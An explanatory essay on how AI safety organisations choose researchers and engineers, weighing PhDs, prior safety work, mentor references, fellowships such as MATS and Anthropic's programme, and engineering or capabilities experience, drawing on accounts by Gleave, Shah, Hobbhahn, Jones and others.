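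Elizabeth Barnes, who later founded METR, knew research engineers at DeepMind who had found it hard to lead projects because of their job title. She also knew someone without a PhD who had left Google Brain partly because of such restrictions and then led a team at OpenAI or Anthropic. Barnes had bad experiences at DeepMind herself, ostensibly because she had no PhD, though she said a lack of research ability could also explain them.

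Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, pointed out that Shah's two examples didn't settle the matter, because DeepMind could let engineers lead projects and still restrict them more than other labs did. DeepMind had separate career ladders for engineers and scientists, with different expectations of each, while OpenAI made no official distinction. Shah still thought that scientists led more often because they had more experience, and that a company with one job title would see similar results "given the same people".

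A rule that classifies people without PhDs as engineers may help create the pattern that seems to justify it. Those who most want to lead have good reason to avoid or leave a company that will probably classify them as engineers, as Barnes's acquaintance did. The ones who stay may therefore be less suited to leading, and a manager who judges them fairly will see that. The rule could also hold back the people who stay. If people learn to judge ideas by proposing them and hearing what experienced researchers think, as Gleave's own account implies, those who spend five years carrying out other people's ideas will fall behind those who get to propose their own.

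Shah could still be right that PhDs tend to make people better at leading. The four of them had only a handful of cases, and each could be interpreted in more than one way. Labs that give everyone the same title could provide better evidence by comparing people with equal years of research experience to see whether those with PhDs lead more often and whether their projects turn out better. No lab has published such a comparison.

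DeepMind's safety team has since relaxed the rule, at least in what it tells applicants. In an undated job-board copy of a posting for an alignment research scientist, Google DeepMind asks for a PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience, the same requirement Shah gave in 2022. In early 2025 the team told applicants that research scientists didn't need a PhD if they could show comparable research skill. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised one shared role and no longer mentioned degrees. Google DeepMind asks engineers for a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related field, or equivalent practical experience.

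Other parts of the company still use academic criteria. In June 2026, DeepMind (2026) advertised for a senior scientist to work on the safety of its Gemini models during the later stages of their training. Applicants need a PhD or equivalent practical experience. They also need at least one publication at a machine learning conference or in a journal, and the posting lists no alternative to this.

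The safety team's move to one title is close to the test Shah described in 2022. If people with PhDs still lead nearly all its projects in a few years, that would give his view some support, though only weak support at first because many of the team's current members joined under the old arrangement.

### What a PhD teaches and what admission selects for

One reader of Gleave and colleagues thought they had missed the most important objection to doing a PhD. The reader said that many PhDs teach bad methods of research and inference, make people possessive about ideas, encourage students to write in ways that sound clever and hide the meaning, and sometimes reward fraud. The reader thought almost any other job would prepare students better for research if they can't find an honest supervisor who does clear, high-quality work.

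Gleave agreed with much of this. He said that some academic labs put publication above everything else or ignore results that others can't reproduce, and he advised applicants to put hard questions to a supervisor's current students. But he denied that almost any other job would be better, because a PhD teaches some habits even when the supervisor is mediocre. He gave three examples:

- Students learn to include a baseline, a simpler method with which to compare a new one.
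- They learn to repeat an experiment with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run.
- They learn to report confidence intervals, which show how precisely the data pin down a result.

Gleave said these things were remarkably often missing from safety research by people who had neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher.

Leaving out these steps can make a finding worthless, even though they sound elementary. Leike said in 2018 that a reinforcement learning system's final performance could vary a great deal when it was trained with ten different seeds. A researcher who ran it once might report a lucky result as an improvement. The mistake could be serious in safety work if, for instance, a company relied on a method for detecting deception that had worked in one run but would have failed in the next three. However, Gleave's observation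 comes from his own reading of the field, and he didn't count how often papers by people with and without PhDs left these steps out.

A different reader doubted that PhDs give much practice in what matters most for leads. This reader, who had done a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimated that students usually spend less than one per cent of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes, and added that most supervisors are too stressed to spend much time training anyone. This is one person's estimate from another field, but it matters because Gleave's argument depends on students getting frequent feedback on their ideas. Someone whose supervisor was rarely available may have spent five years getting better at carrying out research while hardly improving at choosing questions.

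Even if people with PhDs are better researchers on average, the PhD may not be the cause. Gleave had seen plenty of people do well after working under flawed supervisors, and he admitted that the admissions process might explain much of their success. Machine learning programmes were already extremely competitive in 2018, especially at the top universities. Leike advised applicants to publish at least one paper before applying, to show that they could do research. The graduates of a programme that selects such people will be better-than-average researchers even if it teaches them very little.

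If people with PhDs are more able, an employer can prefer them without knowing whether universities trained that ability or selected for it. But the difference matters for people without the degree. If the advantage comes mostly from universities admitting able people, then someone who won a place at a top programme and left after two years to join an industrial lab, as Leike said some students did, should be about as promising as a classmate who stayed. So should someone who could have won a place but never applied. If the training accounts for most of the advantage, both of them missed something that an employer might have to teach.

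Universities also select for things that have little to do with research ability. Another reader of Gleave's essay said that almost everyone they knew who had decided against a PhD did so for personal reasons, such as the low pay, the years it takes and the risk of depression. Getting into a top programme could also mean spending most of an undergraduate degree on research. An employer that requires a PhD rejects all these people, including some who might have been excellent. Gleave replied that many of the drawbacks come from open-ended research itself, where people spend years on uncertain problems with little feedback. If he is right, finishing a PhD at least shows that a person can tolerate these conditions, which is useful to know about a future lead.

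Jobs can provide training too. One of Gleave's critics thought that five years as a research engineer taught research about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better. He or she was also willing to bet that industrial labs would train many more alignment researchers than universities would. Someone else described publishing papers without a degree or much guidance, then joining OpenAI and being mentored by a manager there, but warned against generalising from such an unusual case. Others cited MATS as proof that many experienced researchers are willing to mentor newcomers. In reply, it was pointed out that MATS mentors may meet their students every week, but only for months, while a PhD supervisor does so for years. Neither side had tracked people on both routes to compare how good they became at research.

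Separating the effect of PhD training from that of selection would require comparing applicants a programme narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected. The two groups would have started out nearly equal, so a large difference in their later research would suggest that the training caused it. Gleave has no such comparison, and he bases his claim that PhDs have a better track record than most alternatives on his own impressions.

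### What a first-author paper shows

Publications tell an employer something that the degree alone doesn't, but how much depends on the applicant's place in the list of authors. In machine learning the first author is normally the person who did most of the work. Someone who has been first author of a conference paper has probably taken a project from an early idea to a finished text, dealt with experiments that failed, and answered reviewers' criticisms. The eighth of twelve authors may have done something just as difficult, such as building the software that made the experiments possible, or may have run one small test and commented on a draft. The list doesn't distinguish between them. (Acceptance is also partly a matter of which reviewers a paper happens to get.)

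The timing of a paper within the applicant's PhD also matters. Gleave notes that junior students in many well-run academic labs begin by working closely with senior ones, and he advises them to start on other people's ideas and move to their own after a year or two. A student's earliest first-author paper may therefore show mainly that they could follow a good plan. Later papers are more informative for an employer hiring a lead, especially if they develop a line of research that the supervisor wasn't already pursuing.

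Author order can have a different meaning in large industrial projects. Jones pointed out that the first two authors listed on the paper about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, were both engineers. He used this to show that engineering had become central to research at the labs. It also shows that an employer can't assume first authors chose the research question or would make good research leads.

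### Judging whether a result matters

Gleave believes that a PhD teaches people very well to predict how a project will turn out and to get ideas to work. But he concedes that it does very little to help them judge whether the outcome matters for safety, because academic rewards are mostly unrelated to real-world effects. The exception is a department where other students or staff care about alignment, since students there will practise this judgement with their colleagues.

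This weakens the argument about learning times, which depends on a good researcher being able to quickly learn whatever is special about AI safety. That is plausible for a contributor, who can rely on a lead to choose the problem. But a lead has to choose it. If judging which results matter is as slow to learn as other kinds of research judgement, a newcomer with an excellent PhD may need years more before being ready to lead. Leike's claim that the problems are the same is also easier to accept once somebody has turned a vague worry about AI into an experiment, because until then it isn't clear which machine learning problem to solve.

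Gleave thinks PhD students can make up for much of this while still at university. He suggests writing one- or two-page proposals and showing them to safety researchers, who can say whether success would make a difference, and to other machine learning researchers, who can say whether the idea is feasible and technically interesting. He also recommends internships with safety teams, and reading groups in which one member defends a safety researcher's agenda and the others attack it. His concession is consistent with FAR.AI's criteria for research leads, which require earlier engagement with AI safety but not a PhD.

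## The case for prior safety work and references from safety researchers

If a machine learning PhD does little to teach people which results matter for safety, an employer who cares about that judgement needs other evidence of it. Many look at the applicant's past safety work and ask an experienced safety researcher what it was like to work with them. The strongest supporters of this approach would say they learn more about an applicant from a few months of safety research, seen by someone they trust, than from years of good papers on other subjects.

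One reason to value prior safety work is that it resembles the job. Suppose an applicant has published on image generation and wants to study deception in language models. The employer has to assume that the applicant's skills will carry over, and that the applicant will learn the subject and still enjoy it when experiments fail. If the applicant has already done a small project on deception, the employer has much less to assume.

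A reference from a safety researcher is also useful because the researcher has watched the candidate do research. Readers of a conference paper see mostly the experiments that worked. A mentor who met the candidate every week knows how long they persisted with a failing approach and how much help they needed.

Who the mentor is also matters. A researcher who has supervised twenty newcomers can say that a candidate was among the best three. If the employer has already hired two people on that researcher's recommendation, it knows roughly how far to trust such praise. A reference like this is called calibrated, and a stranger can't give one, however sincere.

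### The MATS interviews of late 2025

The fullest public evidence that employers think this way comes from MATS, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included labs, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks and government bodies. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report. He summarised his impressions and didn't count how many people held each opinion.

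Teichman's explanation starts with a shortage of supervisors. Many talented junior people want to enter the field, but few senior researchers can train them, and each can take on only a few before the quality of supervision falls. An organisation may therefore have the money for another researcher but nobody to supervise them, so it hires only people who need very little supervision. These are usually experienced researchers who can set an agenda and be useful straight away.

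In such an organisation, a hire who turns out to need constant help costs a salary and takes up the time of the senior person on whom everyone else depends, so employers want to be very sure before they make an offer. According to MATS, this makes direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, the dominant signal in hiring, far above "credentials, interviews, or even publications". The word "even" suggests that publications are still among the better kinds of ordinary evidence.

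The shortage explains why employers want to be certain, but it doesn't show that references make them right, because a trusted colleague can also misjudge someone. The explanation also doesn't fit some larger organisations, which had senior staff with time to supervise more people but couldn't hire because of internal rules on headcount.

References from professors carry little weight with the people Teichman interviewed, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". This disadvantages published researchers from outside safety, whose best referees are usually professors. But the complaint is about generic praise. A professor could still help an employer by explaining who chose the research question and what the student did when the first method failed.

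Employers would like mentors to fill in a standard form for everyone who completes a fellowship such as MATS, rating their research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make fellows easier to compare, but only if mentors were willing to give low marks. Mentors who want their fellows to find jobs have much the same reason to exaggerate as professors do.

MATS describes research taste as perhaps the most essential and hardest to cultivate of the skills that employers find lacking. A mentor is well placed to see it because it shows partly in the experiments someone decides not to run, which never appear in a paper.

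AI may be making this sort of evidence more important. Some teams at frontier labs told Teichman that their working processes had "completely changed" within three years, and teams are moving towards agents that build entire software features alone. Senior engineers use these agents far better than junior ones because they notice and correct badly designed code, whereas junior engineers often accept it and end up with code that someone has to rewrite. Organisations expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. As agents take over more of the programming, employers may also learn less about an author's technical skill from a finished paper, while someone who worked alongside the author would still know which decisions the author made.

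At frontier labs, however, prior safety work helps mainly with getting research roles. MATS distinguishes these roles, which involve testing new ideas, from implementation roles, which involve building those ideas into products. An implementer might have to make harmful answers rarer without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can practise this outside a lab, and it takes engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry. Labs therefore fill implementation roles largely from their own engineering staff. Fellows from outside have a better chance at research roles, especially if they have specific expertise, such as evaluating language models, or strong mission alignment.

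An engineer who transfers from a product team may have no record of safety work, but colleagues at the company have watched them work for years. An employer who relies on the observations of people it trusts may therefore prefer someone who did capabilities work at the same company to someone from a safety fellowship.

MATS has an interest in some of these conclusions because it runs a fellowship, and its report describes fellowships as playing a crucial role in hiring. In the same report, MATS thanks its programmes' funders and invites further donations. But Teichman also includes complaints about fellowships that promotional material would have left out. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, the reply was that MATS had not expressly assessed this, so its forecasts about automation have no measured track record behind them.

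### Hobbhahn on both sides of hiring

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, applied for AI safety jobs and started hiring for them about a year later. His personal account, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), describes both. In the late summer of 2022, he was doing a PhD in machine learning and had read extensively about AI safety. He had heard that the field needed more researchers and expected to find a position easily.

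Before applying, Hobbhahn chose five or six organisations. He estimated a 5 to 20 per cent chance of an offer from each, and about a 50 per cent chance of at least one offer overall. He reached the final stage at several of them but received no offers.

In one final interview he couldn't answer some of the detailed questions about the alignment problem, and he knew immediately afterwards that he wouldn't get the job. The interview made him think harder about the subject and led him to change his research agenda. His PhD work had nothing to do with what he wanted to do next, and he made a point of telling interviewers so. A machine learning PhD and a lot of reading had been enough to get him to the last round, but he thought the people who got the jobs were clearly better suited to them.

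By the time he wrote the account, Hobbhahn had conducted perhaps 70 to 100 interviews that year for Apollo Research. He now understood that the search had been so hard because there were many more good applicants than positions, which let safety organisations pick people who would contribute almost immediately. In other industries, he says, employers expect to spend the first couple of months training new staff. In his experience, one of the things safety employers look for most is "good work very close to the work they'd be hired for".

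He illustrates this with two imaginary candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Both have a decent background in machine learning, share the organisation's mission and have interesting project ideas. Candidate B has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code.

The employer can read the code from B's project and judge B's skill directly. B applied for the job after doing the project, which suggests that B enjoyed the work. B also finished the project and wrote it up, which is evidence of productivity and endurance. B already knows enough to be useful sooner. The employer has to guess at all of this for candidate A. Hobbhahn concludes that the project makes a huge difference, even though it took three months and the candidates share about five years of education.

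The example is persuasive partly because A and B are otherwise so alike. Their shared education can't help an employer choose between them, so the choice depends on the project. Hobbhahn doesn't discuss the harder choice between B and a candidate C, who has no interpretability project but has written five excellent first-author papers on something else. An employer who needs help next month might take B, and one who has time for six months of training might reasonably take C. His example also involves public code that any employer can read, so it supports the case for relevant work better than the case for personal references.

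Hobbhahn's view of references and connections differs from that of the people MATS interviewed two years later. He thinks a social network helps a bit but can't make up for missing skills, and that hiring in AI safety is mostly meritocratic. Whenever he felt he had done badly in an interview, he was soon rejected, and when he learned who had been chosen instead, he agreed with the choice. As an interviewer, he found that it is very hard to pretend to be a good machine learning engineer for an hour.

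The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Hobbhahn warns against collecting contacts instead of learning to do the work, while the MATS interviewees value contacts who have seen a candidate's work. But Hobbhahn often knew the successful candidates personally because, he says, the community wasn't very large. In a field that small, it would have been hard to distinguish the best candidates from the best-connected ones.

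His own career also gives some reason to doubt his view that the employers chose correctly. Soon after several organisations turned him down, he founded Apollo Research, which became a well-known evaluator. The employers may still have been right not to hire him for the jobs they had open. He started Apollo because nobody was working on exactly the problem he found most important, detecting deceptive models by experiment, and someone with his own research priority might not have been happy carrying out another team's agenda.

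Hobbhahn had suggested that applicants rejected on their CV alone clearly weren't ready and should spend six months or so building their skills. A MATS mentor who commented on the account disagreed. The mentor had screened a lot of CVs and found that the process was very noisy and tended to favour people with recognisable credentials. The mentor's own applicants do a ten-hour work task, which was far more informative. Many who looked mediocre on paper did well enough on the task to get in, and many who looked strong didn't. Hobbhahn amended his advice after the comment.

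The mentor gave no figures and didn't say how the accepted applicants did afterwards. Still, the comment helps separate close evidence of someone's ability from earlier safety work and references. A ten-hour task gives the selector that evidence, and an applicant can produce it without having either.

### How fellowships produce the evidence

A fellowship extends that task to several months. The fellow researches a real safety question while a mentor watches, and an employer can then ask the mentor how the work went. If the mentor works for the employer, the employer already knows.

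Anthropic's programme grew out of informal arrangements of this kind. In the year before it began, the company's researchers completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators. Anthropic then announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025 and designed mainly for mid-career technical people who wanted to move into safety. The company wanted every fellow to finish with a safety paper as first or joint first author.

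The next version, which Anthropic posted in August 2025, made the element of assessment more obvious. It offered fellows two months, with a possible four more depending on "how well the collaboration is going". Mentors would therefore have to decide after two months whether they wanted to keep working with each fellow, which is close to deciding whether to hire them. The company told applicants that it didn't guarantee jobs but that earlier collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". That month, one of its safety researchers said the fellowship and MATS were probably the company's main source of recruits for safety roles.

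Fellowships now last four months, and Anthropic has reported their results differently each time it has invited applications:

| Application deadline | Outcome at Anthropic | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | Over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer | Over 80% produced papers |
| 26 April 2026 | 25–50% received a full-time offer in previous cohorts | Over 80% produced papers in one earlier cohort |
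| 18 October 2026 | Over 35% of past fellows joined full-time to work on safety | Over 65% published work |

The January figure and the April range count offers, while the latest figure counts people who took a job. Some fellows presumably turn offers down, so the share who received one is probably higher than 35 per cent. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and the publication rate may be lower because the most recent fellows haven't had time to publish, rather than because fellows have become less productive.

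These are high rates for a company with so many applicants, and they show that Anthropic acts on what its mentors see. They don't show that the fellows it hired went on to do better research than people it hired in other ways. Anthropic hasn't published that comparison. Nor do the rates show how much the fellowship itself contributed, because, as with a PhD, the selection for it is demanding. In August 2025, Anthropic put applicants through:

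- a 90-minute programming test
- a 55-minute technical interview
- a 15-minute research discussion
- a five-hour research project at home, followed by a half-hour review

It also collected written feedback from referees and then telephoned them.

Anthropic doesn't publish the proportion of fellows who are new to safety research. When the programme began, it said it was "just as interested" in newcomers with exceptional technical ability, and it still doesn't require a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. The safety researcher who described the programme as a main source of recruits said some fellows had a lot of experience and others had basically none. An outside critic of the programme had the impression that most hadn't spent many years in the safety community.

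A fellowship is also a limited test of research taste. Mentors at Anthropic pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. Like a PhD student's first paper, a good fellowship paper may therefore show only that its author can carry out an experienced researcher's plan. The choice of subject may not even reflect much thought about safety. One reader argued in 2025 that two of the six papers from the programme's previous round weren't mainly about safety. Others disputed this, and one thought that proportion was reasonable because research often takes unplanned directions. Fellows also work mostly with public models and software, so their mentors learn little about how they would cope with a lab's own codebase.

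Some of the employers MATS interviewed said that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. This seriously weakens the argument, because employers say that when supervisors are scarce, they need independence most. MATS's next cohort runs for just under twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, according to its call for applications.

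Fellowships can give safety researchers more time to observe a candidate's work. MATS fellows mentored by Anthropic researchers often get further funding and mentorship to finish their projects. The Astra Fellowship, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, lasts five months. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80 per cent of the programme's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. This is the organiser's own figure, and it measures whether people stayed and found work in the field.

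Other employers would prefer shorter trials with more people. They suggested trials of about four weeks, designed purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. A month may be enough to learn whether someone can work effectively in a particular team, but if three months isn't enough to learn whether they are independent, a month isn't either.

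### Publishing work that strangers can judge

An applicant without a mentor can still make relevant work public. In 2025, Benjamin Todd and Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organisations working on AI safety. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that respondents strongly emphasised showing one's work, whether in blog posts, videos, comments or useful tools. Employers need to know that an applicant can do the job and is "proactive, energetic, and reasonable", and Barnes thinks public work is one of the best ways to show this.

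Hobbhahn's experience was similar. When people asked him to apply for a position or help with a project, they almost always mentioned one of his public blog posts. An employer who has never heard of the author can read a post and form an opinion, which is an advantage over a reference. But a post shows less about how the author works, and nothing about how much help they had. AI tools, which the respondents encouraged people to use and show off, may also be making it easier to produce something impressive.

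80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) is mostly evidence about the AI safety field as a whole rather than about researchers in particular. Several of the 38 respondents thought that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI safety from a short course or fellowship to be hired, but they excluded technical research roles. In the list of programmes respondents recommended most often, BlueDot's introductory courses and the Talos Fellowship, which is for policy careers, came before MATS. Respondents found it hardest to hire potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who knew about AI. 80,000 Hours didn't publish how many respondents gave each answer.

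### Applicants whom nobody in the field has seen work

The main objection to relying on trusted colleagues is that it favours people who already know safety researchers. A researcher with ten good papers and no contacts in AI safety can't supply a calibrated reference without first persuading a safety researcher to work with them. Two equally able people may therefore have very different chances because one studied in Berkeley or London, where many of these programmes are.

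Besides a reference, fellows can get help preparing for interviews. Yong, a former Astra fellow, and Joseph, a programme manager at Constellation, advise candidates that safety interviews vary greatly between organisations, and even between teams, so information about a particular process is valuable. Fellows' mentors and research managers often have such information and may be able to arrange introductions. Other candidates have to write to researchers at the organisation, or look for a contact through university alumni or LinkedIn, and ask for a fifteen-minute conversation.

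Previous safety work also helps in interviews. According to Yong and Joseph, a candidate may have to design an evaluation for deceptive alignment on the spot, name the most neglected alignment problems, or explain what they would do differently in a past project. They advise preparing one or two research directions, ideally connected to the candidate's past projects. Someone who has spent four months discussing these topics with a mentor has had a lot of practice. Yong and Joseph also warn that interviewers may be checking whether a candidate's taste matches the team's. A team that takes recommendations from its friends and then selects for similar taste could miss good ideas from elsewhere.

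Experience in other professions doesn't necessarily make entry easier. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, policy, law and other fields. They called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Most weren't machine learning researchers, and their difficulty could have come from the subject or the roles they wanted as much as from a lack of contacts. But their experience fits what Teichman heard about employers that can't spare the time to train anyone.

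Fellowships are meant to let newcomers in, and to some extent they do. Among 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, only about 12 per cent had done another fellowship first, though the rest may have had other connections. Pay has also become less of an obstacle. Anthropic's weekly stipend in the United States rose from $2,100 in August 2025 to $3,850, or a little more than $65,000 over four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Even so, someone with a permanent job has to give it up or take long leave for a programme that promises no job at the end.

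Fellowships are also very hard to get into, and by one unpublished estimate many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Selectors have to reject most people after seeing very little of their work, and papers and famous employers are the easiest things to look at. An employer that ignores publications when hiring former fellows may therefore still rely on them indirectly, because publications affected who became a fellow.

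Programmes can reduce this effect by giving applicants a realistic task early, as the MATS mentor did. Employers can use work tests and trials to do the same for a good applicant whom nobody knows. But these take up senior researchers' time, which employers say is scarce, while asking a friend about an applicant takes ten minutes.

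## Engineering experience, capabilities jobs and the question of motive

Strangers can often judge an engineer's work more easily than a researcher's, since it is usually quick to check whether software works. Andy Jones relied on this in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, written in November 2021. He asked readers whether, with a few weeks' work, they could add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in it. Nobody had to write the code, and anyone who could honestly answer yes needed no paper or referee before applying. Jones liked the test because it closely resembled the work he and his colleagues did every day. Someone able to change PyTorch, a widely used library, could probably work on Anthropic's own software too.

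### The shortage of engineers

Jones traced the shortage to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in May 2020. Until then, he said, people in AI safety could only predict what might go wrong with powerful AI and how they might fix it. GPT-3 might not threaten humanity, but it might already have some of the faults of later systems, so researchers could begin to run experiments. The experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in the field had learned to manage projects of that size. Anthropic would have welcomed more researchers too, but the lack of great engineers was limiting its safety work. Several other safety organisations told Jones they felt the same.

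He also thought many engineers applied for the wrong jobs. They imagined researchers invented the prototypes and engineers tidied them up, so they applied for research posts and did badly in interviews that tested researchers' strengths rather than their own. At Anthropic, even a prototype took serious engineering. Some of the purest engineers there spent weeks studying learning curves, which show how a model improves during training, and one of the purest researchers spent a week rewriting the protocol that lets programs on different machines call one another. Jones had never seen his colleagues more excited about a new hire than they were about an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

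Jones said the only hard requirements were being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with. He also welcomed experience with distributed systems, ease in reading machine learning papers and expertise in a rare speciality such as security, but several of his colleagues had at most one of these. He did not mention degrees or publications.

Jones's main evidence was that every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before moving into AI safety. This describes how Anthropic chose its engineers, but it doesn't show that they contributed more than the researchers it might have hired instead. Jones was also trying to attract applicants.

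Ordinary industry experience wasn't enough either. One reader, a self-taught programmer who had built websites, had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into machine learning or AI safety. Another asked how an average engineer with five years' experience could reach the standard Jones had in mind. Jones had planned a second essay on that question but found it much harder than he expected.

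Coding agents have since made his test easier to pass, and with a strong one, many more people could probably now add a feature to PyTorch in a few weeks. Ryan Kidd of MATS says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that agents are beginning to lower the engineering barrier to success in AI research. The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 found that experienced engineers got far more out of agents than junior ones did, so experience may be no less valuable than before. But an employer looking for experienced engineers now learns less from whether an applicant's code works and more from whether the applicant can explain why it is well designed.

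### Getting a safety change into Gemini

Four years after Jones's essay, Rohin Shah gave a different reason for wanting engineers. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded on 4 December 2025 and transcribed as *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he said his team at Google DeepMind had many ideas and knew what it needed to do, but found it harder to get those ideas into Gemini, the company's main AI model. Over the previous year or two, the team had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write a cool paper about it. In practice, Shah said, this meant giving more weight to software engineering relative to machine learning research.

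The difficulty arises because Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run it on a single software system. The model has to follow instructions, speak several languages, respond quickly and behave safely, and Shah guessed that there were about a hundred such requirements. Because they all depend on the same weights, engineers who change the training process to improve safety may make the model worse in some way that nobody anticipated.

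A researcher might build a dataset that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers would most obviously use it in post-training, when they shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Shah said that his team sometimes adds a dataset at this stage and finds that the model has become worse at something totally unrelated, so they can't use it. He would find a dataset fairly compelling if its makers could show that it improved a safety measure by a decent amount and did no harm on three other measures where harm seemed likely.

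Even a method that doesn't change the model's weights has drawbacks. If it runs after the model has produced an answer, it may keep the user waiting, and it may need a lot of extra computing power. A method that combines software around the model with readings of its internal workings needs many teams to cooperate. A separate monitor that watches the model in use and alerts staff is much easier to add, as are filters outside the model. The company can aim filters at particular prompts and update them fairly quickly, but Shah said that they can't solve every problem.

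People outside a frontier lab can practise only part of this work. They can train a public model to be safer and check for a few side effects, but they can't test their change against a company's full list of requirements or negotiate with the teams responsible for speed and languages. MATS Research found that labs fill many of these jobs with their own engineers. Someone who has worked on a commercial model at a rival lab also has the relevant practice, although they would have to learn new software.

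Shah expects much of the research to carry over as well. He favours studying what goes wrong in current models, anticipating problems in the next few, and fixing them with fairly normal machine learning, which he thinks looks very similar to capabilities research. He still wants conceptual ability and research taste, because a team that introduces a safety measure has to find out how well it works. That requires good evaluations and care not to overfit to them by raising scores without improving the model's behaviour.

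The team's recruitment is consistent with what he said. In early 2025, Google DeepMind told applicants that its first batch of hiring would focus more on engineers, though it expected a more even split later in the year. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah wrote that they expected the team to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice. The engineering vacancy that Google DeepMind advertised the same month required experience working with research teams. It also listed experience training large models as a preferred qualification, which many applicants could only have gained in a capabilities job.

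All this evidence comes from one team, and it concerns which people are scarce. A team gains more from another engineer if it already has plenty of ideas, but not if it lacks a good one. Whether the field has enough good ideas depends on how hard the problem is. Shah thinks that ordinary methods will probably prevent catastrophe. A reader of the transcript was much less confident, and argued that the most serious problems might appear only after AI had changed fundamentally, so current work could be largely irrelevant. Shah doesn't count the good behaviour of current models as much evidence about future ones. If the reader is right, the field still needs people who can invent new approaches, and a record of landing changes in Gemini is weak evidence of that ability.

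### Why an evaluator may want capabilities experience

A capabilities job teaches some evaluators about what they are trying to measure. In 2024, METR was building tests of whether AI systems could do AI research and development. It worried that systems able to improve AI might cause new dangerous abilities to emerge far faster than people could respond. METR wanted the first tests to identify when a model was good enough at this work to justify protective measures, such as security that could withstand attacks by states. Over time, it wanted tests that tracked progress smoothly, so that evaluators wouldn't be surprised.

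METR said that its main bottleneck was a lack of researchers and engineers with substantial experience of machine learning research and development. To test whether a model can do this work, an evaluator needs tasks that resemble it, and someone without the experience could easily set a task that looks like research but leaves out what makes research hard. Someone who has trained large models knows which parts take a skilled colleague an afternoon and which take a month. They can also tell a real improvement from a trick that only raises the score, and they are more likely to notice when a model has failed because the task was faulty.

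The argument applies less well to other evaluations. Someone testing whether a model will deceive its users may learn more from earlier work on deception than from years spent making training runs faster. METR was also describing one research programme at one time, and capabilities experience was only one way to qualify for its technical team.

### Asking why someone wants to move

Skill is only part of what these employers want. In the second half of his test, Jones asked people for their thoughts on AI and the future, hoping for a nuanced, carefully considered answer. One reader thought this would be a terrible interview question because it would select for people who speak well and sound thoughtful. Other technology companies already reject many people who can talk but can't program, the reader said, so those people would make up a large share of the applicants still looking for work.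 They could also rehearse their answers now that Jones had published the question. The reply was that engineers were only supposed to ask themselves the question.

Jones listed caring about AI safety as a welcome extra for engineers rather than a hard requirement, although he also wrote that Anthropic was short of "aligned" engineers. When someone asked whether the company would want a great engineer who was sceptical about the alignment problem, the answer was yes, with the warning that such an engineer might not be interested in Anthropic.

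Google DeepMind's safety team puts more weight on motive. Farquhar and Shah say the team gets a lot done because its members share a mission, which lets them coordinate in ways that other teams struggle to. They don't rule out people from capabilities jobs, but they expect them to explain why they want to move to safety. Motive may matter especially in implementation work. An engineer who has to fit a safety measure around many other requirements will often find reasons to weaken it, and someone who never thought it important may give way too soon.

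Smaller employers seem to take a similar view. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, interviewed hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the managers struggled to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. Few applicants have five or more years of direct safety experience, so employers accept what BlueDot calls the next best thing, a record of excellence on similar projects elsewhere. Mission alignment also "helps bridge the gap".

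BlueDot's example candidates suggest that employers look for different achievements in engineers and in research leads, even when neither has worked on safety. The good engineer has shipped high-quality code at a large technology company or a fast-moving startup, and can turn vague requirements into a working system. The research lead is a recognised expert who has publications and collaborators and is good at asking questions that open up new directions. Both are composites that BlueDot put together for illustration, so they don't show what any single employer requires.

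As evidence of motive, the managers wanted applicants to explain in their own terms why the work matters and, ideally, to have made career choices that reflected this belief. A capabilities job is also a career choice, so it can count against an applicant. BlueDot gives a practical reason for caring about motive. These organisations have fewer than fifty staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they need people who will stay for something other than money.

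Leaving a capabilities job can be good evidence of motive if the person gives up a lot. METR said in 2024 that its pay was competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, excluding equity. Someone who left a frontier lab for METR might have kept a similar salary but given up valuable shares. The evidence is weaker when the new job pays as well as the old one, as it may at Redwood Research. People also leave jobs because they are bored or dislike their manager, so an employer would still need to ask why a candidate left.

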